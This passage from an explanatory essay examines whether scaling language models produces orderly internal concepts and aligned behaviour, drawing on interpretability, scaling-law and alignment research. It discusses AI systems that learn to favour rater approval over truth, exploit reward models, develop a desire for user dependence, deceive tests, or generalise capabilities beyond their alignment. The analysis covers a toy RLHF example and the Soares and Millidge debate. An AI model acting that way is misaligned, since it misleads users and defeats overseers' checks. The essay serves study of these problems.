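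Two of the original authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since helped to show that gradient descent can produce more orderly neurons without any visitors. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network was trained to compress and reconstruct its activations. The first network was penalized when the reconstruction was poor, which encouraged regular patterns. Its neurons looked more orderly than those of a network trained without the penalty, although the two networks drew almost identical butterflies.

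The penalty rewards regular patterns, so better-looking neurons are not very surprising. A separate test on arithmetic is more informative. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers to divide numbers in a system that wraps around after 96, as a clock wraps around after 12. The typical model with the penalty reached 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many training steps as the typical model without it. This weakens the suggestion that good representations need open-ended search. The butterfly test strengthens the more basic claim that neither a network's loss nor its size determines how orderly it is inside, because both stayed nearly the same while the neurons changed.

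The most technical objection is about the choice of basis, the set of directions used to describe a layer's activity. Single neurons are only one possible basis. The trained skull might have a clean feature for the mouth that is spread over many neurons, each of which looks messy by itself. The objection is serious because features in language models are often spread out this way.

In response, Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained network using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The images became slightly tidier but still looked very different from those of the evolved network. Since this is only one of many possible bases, they also changed weights along random directions, which is like rotating a layer at random and then changing one weight. The evolved network's skull image stayed symmetric and changed in meaningful ways, while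 the trained network's became distorted.

The second answer is convincing about symmetry. If every feature in a layer were symmetric, any mixture of them would be too, and testing random directions would reveal this. The answer is less convincing for a single orderly feature among many disorderly ones, because a random direction would almost always mix them together. A method that searches for such features, such as a sparse autoencoder, would be a fairer test.

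Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, supports Kumar and colleagues with a theoretical argument: networks can match on every external measurement and still respond differently when someone edits their internal parts. Thomas also argues that ordinary training systematically produces fractured representations, but the paper has no experiments. It is easier to accept that training permits fractured solutions than that it tends to produce them.

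### Independent parts and repeated parts

Two 2026 papers extend the dispute to transformers and reach conclusions that at first seem to conflict. One is about whether a model keeps independent things separate, and the other is about whether it recognises the same thing in different forms.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used training data built from five hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols was encoded as one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The model saw only the token's number, which did not show that the token had five parts.

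To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current state of each process. If a process has three possible states, two probabilities describe the estimate, because the three sum to 1. Estimating five such processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. The model could instead track the probability of every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. When the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well, so they have the same loss.

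The transformers learned the compact method. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, whereas tracking every combination would have needed 135. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles. The main model's activations had 120 dimensions, but a model with 480, enough for all 242 numbers, gave similar results. Lack of room therefore cannot explain why the models represented the processes separately.

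Shai and colleagues then made separate estimates of the five processes less accurate by replacing some tokens at random. A token that looks wrong for one process is more likely to be a random replacement, which carries no information about the other four either, so the best predictions require the model to estimate the processes together. The models still reduced their activity to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred steps. They later expanded into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy when random tokens were common, but kept the separate estimates throughout training when random tokens were rare.

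This is strong evidence that small transformers are biased toward factored representations, and Shai and colleagues call it a reason for representational optimism. They consider it plausible that the bias extends to large models, which have too many things to represent to store every combination. But a fourfold difference in width is a small test of scale. In simple recurrent networks, relatives of the LSTM, the pattern was less clear in wider networks. Each process also appeared in only one form, so the models had no opportunity to learn the same thing twice.

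In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) made up to eight copies of a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens and wrote each text in one of the copies. The word "apple" might be token 500 in one copy and token 16,884 in the next. Nothing else about the language changed, so a model that learned how the copies correspond could learn English once and use it in all of them. Without that, a model trained on eight copies would have to learn English eight times, each time from an eighth of the data.

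The models behaved much more like the latter. A model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. The final loss rose with the number of copies at all six sizes tested, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters.

With two copies, the penalty was about 0.15 nats per token in a model with 14.7 million parameters, which means the model gave the correct token roughly 14 percent less probability. The penalty was also about 0.15 nats in the model with about a billion parameters when little of the data was there to help it connect the copies. With eight copies, the penalty was about 0.42 nats in the smaller model and between 0.35 and 0.44 in the larger one. The set-ups differed and most results come from a single run, but there is no sign that having nearly seventy times as many parameters eliminated the penalty.

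A better, unified solution was available in every case, but as with the skull, ordinary training from a random start did not find it. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting values, the models learned as fast as with a single vocabulary, even though the values could drift apart. They also trained a model on one vocabulary and then duplicated its token representations. After a further 2 percent of the original training, the model worked well on all the copies.

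Showing the models how the copies correspond helped surprisingly little. Howe and Wingate added passages that gave the same text in two vocabularies, one after the other. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with most numbers of copies they predicted ordinary text no better than before. Evidently, a model can learn to translate between two vocabularies without using one representation for both. With eight copies, the translation data did reduce the penalty, but at a billion parameters it had to make up half of the training data.

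Real languages share names, numbers and many words, which gives a model more help than copied vocabularies do. But in models with 87 to 620 million parameters trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia, a shared vocabulary worked only slightly better than two separate ones. These models had little training for their size. Howe and Wingate cite research from 2025 in which frontier models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, consistently failed to recall facts in one language if Wikipedia contained them only in another. The models may have separate representations for each language, or they may have one representation of each fact and fail to reach it from the other language. Howe and Wingate accept that the problem may disappear at a larger scale than they could test.

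## The view that concepts arrive with scale but control does not

On the third view, even if a large enough model represents honesty once, cleanly, and much as people do, it might still lie. *Value generalisation theory of change*, an essay on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), distinguishes an AI that knows which course of action people would think best from one that follows it. Holders of the third view think that scale gives a model this knowledge but doesn't make the model act on it.

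Some people in the industry expected scale to bring both concepts and control. On the podcast 20VC in October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalled that in 2018 and 2019, when researchers were working out the scaling laws, the prevailing hypothesis was that alignment would follow from scaling (InternetUA, *Пастка масштабування*, 2026). Models did become more capable, as he had expected, but he now thinks alignment may be a different and harder problem (凤凰网, *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了*, 2026). His account is useful testimony about what people hoped for, but weak evidence about the models themselves. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it offers tools for supervising AI agents.

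### Why prediction leaves behaviour open

Representing human values helps a model predict human writing, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the model acts on those values, as the example of the swindler's letter showed. Developers try to connect the model's concepts of these values to its behaviour in later training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If several of the model's concepts would explain the ratings equally well, training can tie its behaviour to any of them. A larger model probably has more of these concepts, so scale can make the outcome less certain.

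### A model that represents both truth and approval

Suppose a model answers health questions and represents both whether each possible answer is true and whether the rater will approve of it. Let T be 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false, and let A be 1 if the rater will approve of it and −1 if the rater will reject it. The model scores each answer as aT + bA and chooses the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights a and b until approved answers score 1 and rejected answers score −1.

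If the rater knows the right answer to every training question, T and A are always equal, and the score is (a + b)T. Any weights a and b that add up to 1 then fit the ratings perfectly, so a model that uses only truth has the same loss as one that uses only approval.

After training, a user asks whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. It doesn't, but the rater believes that it does.

| Answer | Truth only | Equal mix | Mostly approval | Approval only |
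|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any true answer the rater approves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any false answer the rater rejects | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "No, it doesn't" (true, rejected) | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| "Yes, it does" (false, approved) | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The way the model stores its concepts, not the ratings, can determine which of these models training produces. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and produces the equal mix. Suppose instead that the activations encode approval twice as strongly, as 2 and −2. Gradient descent then raises b twice as fast as a, and each unit of b also has twice the effect on the score. Approval ends up with four times the influence of truth, 0.8 against 0.2, and the model's answer to the user is that shaving thickens hair.

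A probe would recover the truth equally well from all four models, but an intervention would distinguish them. Switching T from 1 to −1 while holding A fixed lowers the score by 2 in the truth-only model, by 1 in the equal mix, by 0.4 in the model that mostly follows approval, and not at all in the model that follows only approval.

Rater mistakes make the problem worse. If the rater misjudges 20 of 1,000 training answers, a model that predicts the rater's approval matches all 1,000 ratings, while one that judges the answers correctly matches 980. The ratings now distinguish the two models, but the wrong one scores higher. No set of ratings can correct this, because a model that predicts approval perfectly matches every rating. Developers need some evidence that does not depend on the rater's opinion, such as a laboratory result or whether a program runs.

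A small model may avoid the problem because it cannot predict the rater's mistakes, so truth is the best rule available to it. A larger model may be able to predict them and so have the problem. The example shows only that this can happen, since real models have far more than two concepts to draw on, and developers can include questions on which truth and popular belief differ.

### Testing for control and trust

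People in this dispute often call a model "controllable" or "trustworthy" without saying what evidence would show this, but both words can be given testable definitions. A model is controllable in some respect if people can specify a change in its behaviour, make the change, and observe it on new inputs while the rest of the behaviour stays within an agreed limit. It is trustworthy for a task if its rate of serious errors in use stays below an agreed level, including on questions that nobody checks or where the right answer is unpopular. A system can have one property without the other. A pocket calculator is trustworthy for arithmetic although its owner cannot change how it adds, and a model could respond well to every adjustment but still make too many mistakes to be trusted.

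Researchers gain some control over a model when they can find concepts in it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, in a summary of work by the researcher Owain Evans, describes persona vectors, which researchers obtain by comparing a model's activations on examples with and without a trait such as sycophancy. They can use the difference to strengthen or weaken the trait. But the difference does not capture everything the model represents about a complicated idea such as evil, so a researcher who weakens a trait this way cannot assume that it has gone. These changes can also have side effects. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), recalls that when Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

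Trust becomes harder to establish as models are given tasks where errors do more harm. Suppose one model drafts letters that a person checks, and another makes payments on its own. If a serious error by the second costs 1,000 times as much, its error rate must be 1,000 times lower to keep the expected cost per task the same. A model that makes serious errors at a rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without one. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100, a tester needs about 300 tests without a serious error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000, and all of them must resemble the situations in which the model will be used.

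Amodei thinks AI is already kept out of many financial and safety-critical uses because no one can set limits on a model's errors, and a few mistakes there could do great harm. Testing is also a poor way to find deception, because a deceptive model would try to pass. Amodei compares such a test to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants researchers to be able to look inside a model, as a doctor looks at a brain scan, and find dishonesty or a tendency to seek power before the model is in use.

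In his essay, Amodei also argues that scaling produces rich concepts, but he treats understanding them as a separate task that may not be finished in time. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he thinks AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

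He also admits that a complete list of concepts would not alone make a model safe. The essay's best practical evidence is an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but the teams knew the model had a flaw, and finding a flaw is easier than showing that a model has none.

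Nadella's answer is to rely less on the model. In a post that October, he called for strict controls outside it, including human oversight, tamper-proof logs and independent audits, according to Free Press Journal's *'Trust The Model The Least'*. Businesses would assume that any model might already be compromised and limit what it can reach. This could make the whole system trustworthy for some tasks even if the model isn't. It works less well when the model's advice is the product, because restricting access doesn't stop a user from believing a false answer about shaving. Nadella doesn't regard these controls as a substitute for alignment. He said at the DealBook Summit in November that "we are in a world of hurt" if alignment doesn't happen (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*).

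### Which generalises further

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment does, meaning that they carry over better to situations unlike those in training. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate reasoning and planning from many different tasks, because the same logic underlies them all. But what it uses those abilities for can vary freely, and nothing comparable pulls it towards what people want. Soares therefore expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

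*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the difference by comparing two flaws. In the first, a model has learned from a quirk in its training data that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. When it uses a wrong logarithm to model a suspension bridge, the results don't fit together, so it can trace the mistake and correct it. In the second, developers tried to train a model to be nice, but flattery earned slightly better ratings, and the model also came to want people to depend on it. This desire doesn't make any calculation fail, so if the model notices it, whether it keeps or drops the desire depends on the values it already has.

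This is a strong argument about how flaws persist. The model that follows approval would not improve by learning more about hair, because it already represents the right answer. The essay acknowledges that a model would have a reason to correct itself if it wanted to have the values its developers intended. But the developers would first have to instil that desire accurately.

Soares's main historical evidence is weaker. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and do not eat in order to reproduce. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not come to want it, whereas a language model has a detailed concept of honesty before anyone trains it to be honest. Developers can also examine their models and change the training, and Soares agrees that this gives them a better chance than natural selection had.

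Beren Millidge (2024) defends the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Millidge argues that people discuss their values constantly, so a model learns them largely as a by-product of learning to predict text. The most relevant evidence Millidge gives is the reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use in place of the raters. A reward model is often a small addition to a language model, sometimes a single linear layer, which suggests that the language model's activations already contain most of the information needed to judge an answer.

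The general principle here is that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. The principle is convincing when the judge can see everything relevant, as with a proof, but a plan whose effects will appear over ten years is harder to judge. Millidge also suggests that a cautious system could treat anything it is unsure about as bad. That would help the equal-mix model, which scores both answers about shaving at 0, but not the model that follows only approval, because it gives the false answer the highest possible score.

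Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "alignment". Millidge mostly means the ability to judge outcomes by human values, while Soares means a system's tendency to pursue good outcomes. Both could be right, since a model could judge well in unfamiliar situations and still act badly in them. They still disagree about how easily developers can get a model to act on good judgement. Experimental results are mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, extra training on documents meant to encourage good behaviour had an effect in tests close to the training material, but the effect faded in more realistic tests. The company has also reported that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations improved behaviour elsewhere.

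### Safety methods that improve with computation

Another reply accepts that scale alone does not make models controllable, but proposes using computation to control them. Its supporters call this the Sweet Lesson, after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They want safety methods that also improve with more computation. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and a longer debate should make the honest answer easier to recognise. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would estimate how likely an action is to cause catastrophe, and its estimates would approach the correct ones as computation increases. Interpretability could also improve with computation, if sparse autoencoders find the most important features first and larger autoencoders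 find the rest.

A method that improves with more computation can still improve at the wrong thing. When developers train a model to score well with a reward model, the score keeps rising, but the real quality of the answers eventually falls as the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A larger reward model reduces the gap between score and quality. But if it learned from raters who believe that shaving thickens hair, even a perfect copy of their judgement would reward the false answer. Supporters of the Sweet Lesson recognise this, and want theorists to work out what a method would produce with unlimited computation and experimenters to check whether the theory's assumptions hold. Debate, for example, relies heavily on lies being easier to expose than to defend, but a dishonest debater might hide an error in an argument too long for anyone to search.

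Although Millidge is much more hopeful than Soares, neither expects prediction alone to align a model. Soares expects models to answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, and so regards good answers as little evidence of alignment. Millidge does not claim to fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error, and warns that a capable model may find ways to exploit a weaker reward model.

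They disagree about how difficult the remaining work is and whether it gets harder as models improve. Whether it does may depend on which kind of training is scaled up. Training on more human writing should give a model a better concept of what people value. More reinforcement learning ties its behaviour more closely to whatever earns reward, and *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* predicts that engineers will find it harder to foresee what earns reward as tasks become longer and models have more freedom in how they complete them. Nadella seems to share this worry. According to InternetUA, he doubts that reinforcement learning can guarantee safety and thinks models have to be aligned earlier, while they are still learning to predict text.

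## What averaging over a large dataset removes, and what it leaves in

Scale reduces some kinds of noise more readily than others. More data reduces the error that comes from seeing too few examples, and a wider network seems to reduce interference between features that share space inside it. Writers' mistakes are harder to remove, because a model lowers its loss by reproducing them. A common argument for scale is that any single text may be careless, biased or odd, but a model that learns from billions of them should end up with what they have in common. Whether this is right depends on which kind of noise is meant.

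### Too few examples

Suppose writers follow a certain phrase with the word "the" 30 percent of the time, and a model has to learn this figure from examples. After 100 examples its estimate will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points, and after 10,000 by about 0.46. Averages behave this way in general. If n independent observations each have a variance of σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), the variance of their average is

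σ² / n

The typical error is the square root of this, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as accurate. Error that shrinks this way is called estimation noise.

The formula depends heavily on the word "independent". If any two observations have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

Averaging more observations reduces only the independent part of their error. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average of an unlimited number of observations is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. Similarly, a thousand websites that copy one news report add little information to the report itself.

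In 2026, Beren Millidge compared a model in training to a telescope, with the model's capacity as the aperture and the length of training or the amount of new data as the exposure time. A larger aperture gathers more light, a longer exposure averages out more of the noise, and either one brings out finer detail. The comparison fits the long tail of patterns well. A pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens is invisible in a small dataset but appears about a thousand times in a trillion tokens. But longer training or more data only gives a language model a more faithful picture of what people have written, including their mistakes.

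Averaging out noise is probably not the main way extra data helps. If estimation noise were the whole problem, doubling the data would halve the part of the loss that depends on data. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that this part falls only as the inverse cube root of the amount of data, so halving that part of the loss takes eight times as much data. Their formula fits the results from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. They argue that progress is slow because each training step corrects a model's predictions less as they become more confident, and that more data helps mainly because it comes with more steps. The usual explanation is that extra data brings in ever rarer patterns. If Liu and Gore are right, developers could sometimes reuse good data instead of finding more, though they accept that their account needs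 further testing.

### Mistakes that a perfect predictor copies

Suppose 60 percent of writers answer some question correctly and 40 percent get it wrong. The model minimises its loss by giving the right answer a probability of 0.6. More data reduces the noise in the model's estimate, which brings it closer to 0.6 rather than 1. Even with unlimited data, if a program draws the model's answers at random according to these probabilities, the model is wrong 40 percent of the time, just as the writers are.

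Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every source answers every question equally often, a perfect predictor is an average of its sources. Its expected score is the average of their scores, so it cannot be higher than the best source's score.

The simplest way to do better is to change how the program picks an answer. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls this. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the right answer keeps its probability of 60 percent. At 0.5 it has 69 percent, and at 0.1 it has 98 percent. Near zero, the program always picks the likeliest answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the writers. The network is the same at every temperature, so the gain comes entirely from how people use it.

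Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games drawn from a collection of about a billion played on Lichess, a free chess website. The training data included only the moves and results, not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The first model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

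At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither did better than the best players it had learned from. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way, because a vote among them then removes the blunders.

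The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, its players agreed with one another more than the players in the weaker datasets did. Random mistakes may explain the difference between a 1000 player and a 1500 player, but they do not explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The explanation is plausible, but none of the models got much beyond 1500 and all had the same number of parameters, so the networks themselves could also be the limit. Training a larger network on the same games would help settle this.

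The experiment is good evidence that a model can outperform everyone it learned from, but not that it found ideas the players lacked. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors".

### Voters who share a misconception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics of such votes to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing between two options by majority. If the voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

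Suppose, though, that on 30 percent of questions the voters share a misconception, and each is right only 40 percent of the time.

| Voters | Right on ordinary questions | Right on questions with a misconception | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

As the group grows, overall accuracy levels off at 70 percent. A large enough group gets every ordinary question right and every question with a misconception wrong, even though a single voter would get 40 percent of the misconception questions right. The size of the majority can't be used to tell the two kinds of question apart, because about 60 percent of the voters agree on either kind. The chapter *Jury theorems* concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is wrong in almost all real applications.

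The same holds for a language model. More text from the same writers gives it a better estimate of how common the misconception is, and a low temperature then makes it consistently wrong. This is one way models come to repeat popular falsehoods. In the vote, adding more voters like these doesn't help, but having better-informed ones would. If more than one voter in six always knew the answer, and the others were still right 40 percent of the time, the right answer would have a majority.

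Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied when a model can benefit from sources like these. They trained language models on text from simulated sources that each knew part of a fictional world of people and places. With 100 sources that each had only 20 percent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, where it always gives its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources. The correct answer could be the most common one even at 20 percent because the sources made their mistakes independently, which scattered the wrong answers over many names.

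Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote is unreliable. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer might be right on 90 percent of legal questions and 50 percent of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse, so that each is right 70 percent of the time overall. If the lawyer writes 80 percent of the legal texts and the doctor 80 percent of the medical ones, a model that gives each answer exactly as often as the texts do is right 82 percent of the time, which is better than either of them, without any change of temperature. This does not contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that every source answers every question equally often. In the simulated world, a model with enough sources came close to perfect accuracy when each source knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, provided that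 the sources mostly kept to their own subjects.

Models had more trouble combining facts when no single source contained them all. For example, a question might ask for the currency of the country where someone was born, when one source gave the birthplace and another the currency. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, while a simple shortcut got 20 percent. Varying the wording of the training texts raised the model's score to 37 percent, and letting it write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60 percent. In early trials, larger models did little better.

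### Whether training prefers the truth

Real models predict imperfectly, and this might bias them towards the truth. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so they may be harder to learn than correct answers, which fit together. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the training data, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total probability.

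A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 percent to the correct solution when the errors were random, and 49 percent when they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on related data, assigned it 54 to 57 percent against random errors and 49 to 51 percent against a consistent rule. These figures show no sign that larger models were better at rejecting a consistent falsehood. In separate tests where the false rule's solutions outnumbered the correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the false solution in 90 percent of pairs.

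The preference for truth is therefore modest, and Krestnikov shows that it is easy to exaggerate. A test that compares the correct solution with a single wrong one gives 87 percent for the 86-million-parameter model, because the model splits its probability of being wrong among many wrong solutions. The reason for the preference is also unclear. Krestnikov expected false rules that took more information to store to do worse against the true rule, but two experiments designed to show this failed to do so. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, did somewhat worse, so consistency alone doesn't decide the outcome.

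Developers sometimes poll several models, rather than several writers, in the hope that their errors will cancel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark every well-informed model wrong for giving the same correct answer.

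*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, shows that a vote among models can keep the errors they share. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, about what 15 random guessers would achieve on four-option questions.

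A model's wrong answers can become more alike even as it makes fewer errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares repeated answers from the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the wrong answers more alike, which weakens a vote over the repeated answers. But the model was also wrong less often, so the number of problems where this similarity mattered fell by a factor of 2.7.

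### Interference inside the network

Even with perfect data, a model has to fit its features into a limited space. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, each pair of directions had an overlap of −0.5, which is 0.25 when squared. No arrangement of the three can make the largest squared overlap any smaller. For ν directions in m dimensions, the limit is

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

This gives 1/4 for three directions in two dimensions. For 50,000 directions, it gives just under 1/1,000 in 1,000 dimensions and just under 1/2,000 in 2,000. When features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the network's width (the length of its lists of activations) roughly halves the limit.

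In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that this geometry helps explain why larger models have lower loss. They trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and used a training setting called weight decay to control how many features each network stored.

Some of the networks stored only the most common features, with little overlap. Their loss came from the features they left out, so it depended on how common those were, and it followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. Other networks stored all the features with overlap. Their loss was roughly proportional to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies, although it fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest. In Amodei's account of the long tail, a small network has not learned the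 rarer patterns, whereas these networks stored them but could not separate them.

Liu and colleagues tested which description fits real models using four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, which turns activations into token scores. The models stored far more of these directions than they had dimensions, and the average squared overlap between directions was roughly proportional to 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to 1/width^0.91, with a margin of 0.04 on the exponent, so doubling the width removed about 47 percent of it. In the Chinchilla models, however, doubling the width came with nearly six times as many parameters.

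The fit is close, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that it does not identify the cause. The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured are in the output head and do not show why the loss falls across the whole network. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies. Until someone does this, the match between the toy networks and the real ones gives good reason to take the explanation seriously but does not prove it.

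Wider models usually also have more layers, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated them using about 200 results from the Chinchilla models. The loss fell as width to the power −0.98 and as the number of layers to the power −1.2, though the exponent for layers is much less certain. Width therefore still has an effect when depth has its own term. They think depth helps because most of the middle layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, much as σ²/n shrinks with more observations. If so, many of the extra layers in a deeper model refine what earlier layers computed rather than building more abstract concepts from it.

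The exact power may also vary. In a toy model from *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the final loss was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 1.30. Overlap can also help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to store which words appear in pieces of internet text. When words tended to occur together, the networks arranged their directions so that the overlap helped to recover those words. For related concepts, there may therefore be less noise for a wider network to remove than the simple geometry suggests.

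Reducing interference also doesn't merge duplicate mechanisms, such as separate ones for adding pencils and adding chickens. The fall in loss with width is therefore compatible with Kumar and colleagues' sceptical view of internal structure.

### Errors that need other data or another objective

Liu and Gore combine the effects of data, width and depth in one formula, where D is the amount of data, m the width and ℓ the number of layers:

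L = a / D^(1/3) + b / m + c / ℓ + L₀

The numbers a, b and c differ between model families. By one calculation, when developers divide a fixed amount of computation optimally, the terms for data, width and depth contribute to the loss in the ratio 3:2:1. Increasing scale shrinks all three terms but not L₀, the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable.

Part of L₀ is harmless because it comes from unpredictable choices between good words. But L₀ also includes writers' mistakes. Suppose 40 percent of writers answer a question correctly and 60 percent give the same wrong answer. A model that copies these proportions has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the answer. A better-informed model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 2.05 bits, and further training on the same text would move it back towards the wrong answer. A lower loss on such questions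 is therefore evidence that the model has learned what people say about them, rather than which answer is right.

| Source of error | What reduces it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | More independent examples | More copies of the same examples |
| Scattered mistakes by writers | Choosing the likeliest answer, with enough data to identify it | More data alone, if the program draws answers at a temperature of 1 |
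| Misconceptions that writers share | Text from better-informed people, or training against an outside check | More text from the same writers, a lower temperature, or a vote |
| Interference between features | A wider network, if the account by Liu and colleagues is right | More data for a network that is already well trained |

Scale may still help indirectly with shared misconceptions. A larger model is probably better at recognising whether a text comes from a medical journal or a casual conversation, and it can then predict different answers for each. The model would then contain the right answer even if most writers were wrong. But something other than the prediction loss has to make it answer like the journal when an ordinary user asks.

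Developers can do this by giving more weight to expert sources, if enough such text exists, but they then have to decide who the experts are. The other remedy, as with the mistaken raters in the shaving example, is to train on results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but many questions have no such results.

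## Whether larger models form more concepts, and the same ones

Amodei's account of the long tail predicts that a network learns common patterns first and rarer ones as it grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a similar idea into a quantitative theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. They also suppose that networks learn the most useful skills first, and that how often each skill is needed follows a power law.

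Suppose the second most common skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and the kth 1/k² as often. Suppose each prediction requires exactly one skill, and lacking it adds one bit of loss. Each skill also takes up 1,000 parameters and takes 100 examples to learn.

| Skills learned | Predictions covered | Remaining loss (bits) | Parameters needed | Training examples needed |
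|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.2% | 0.058 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0060 | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 99.94% | 0.00061 | 1 million | 164 million |

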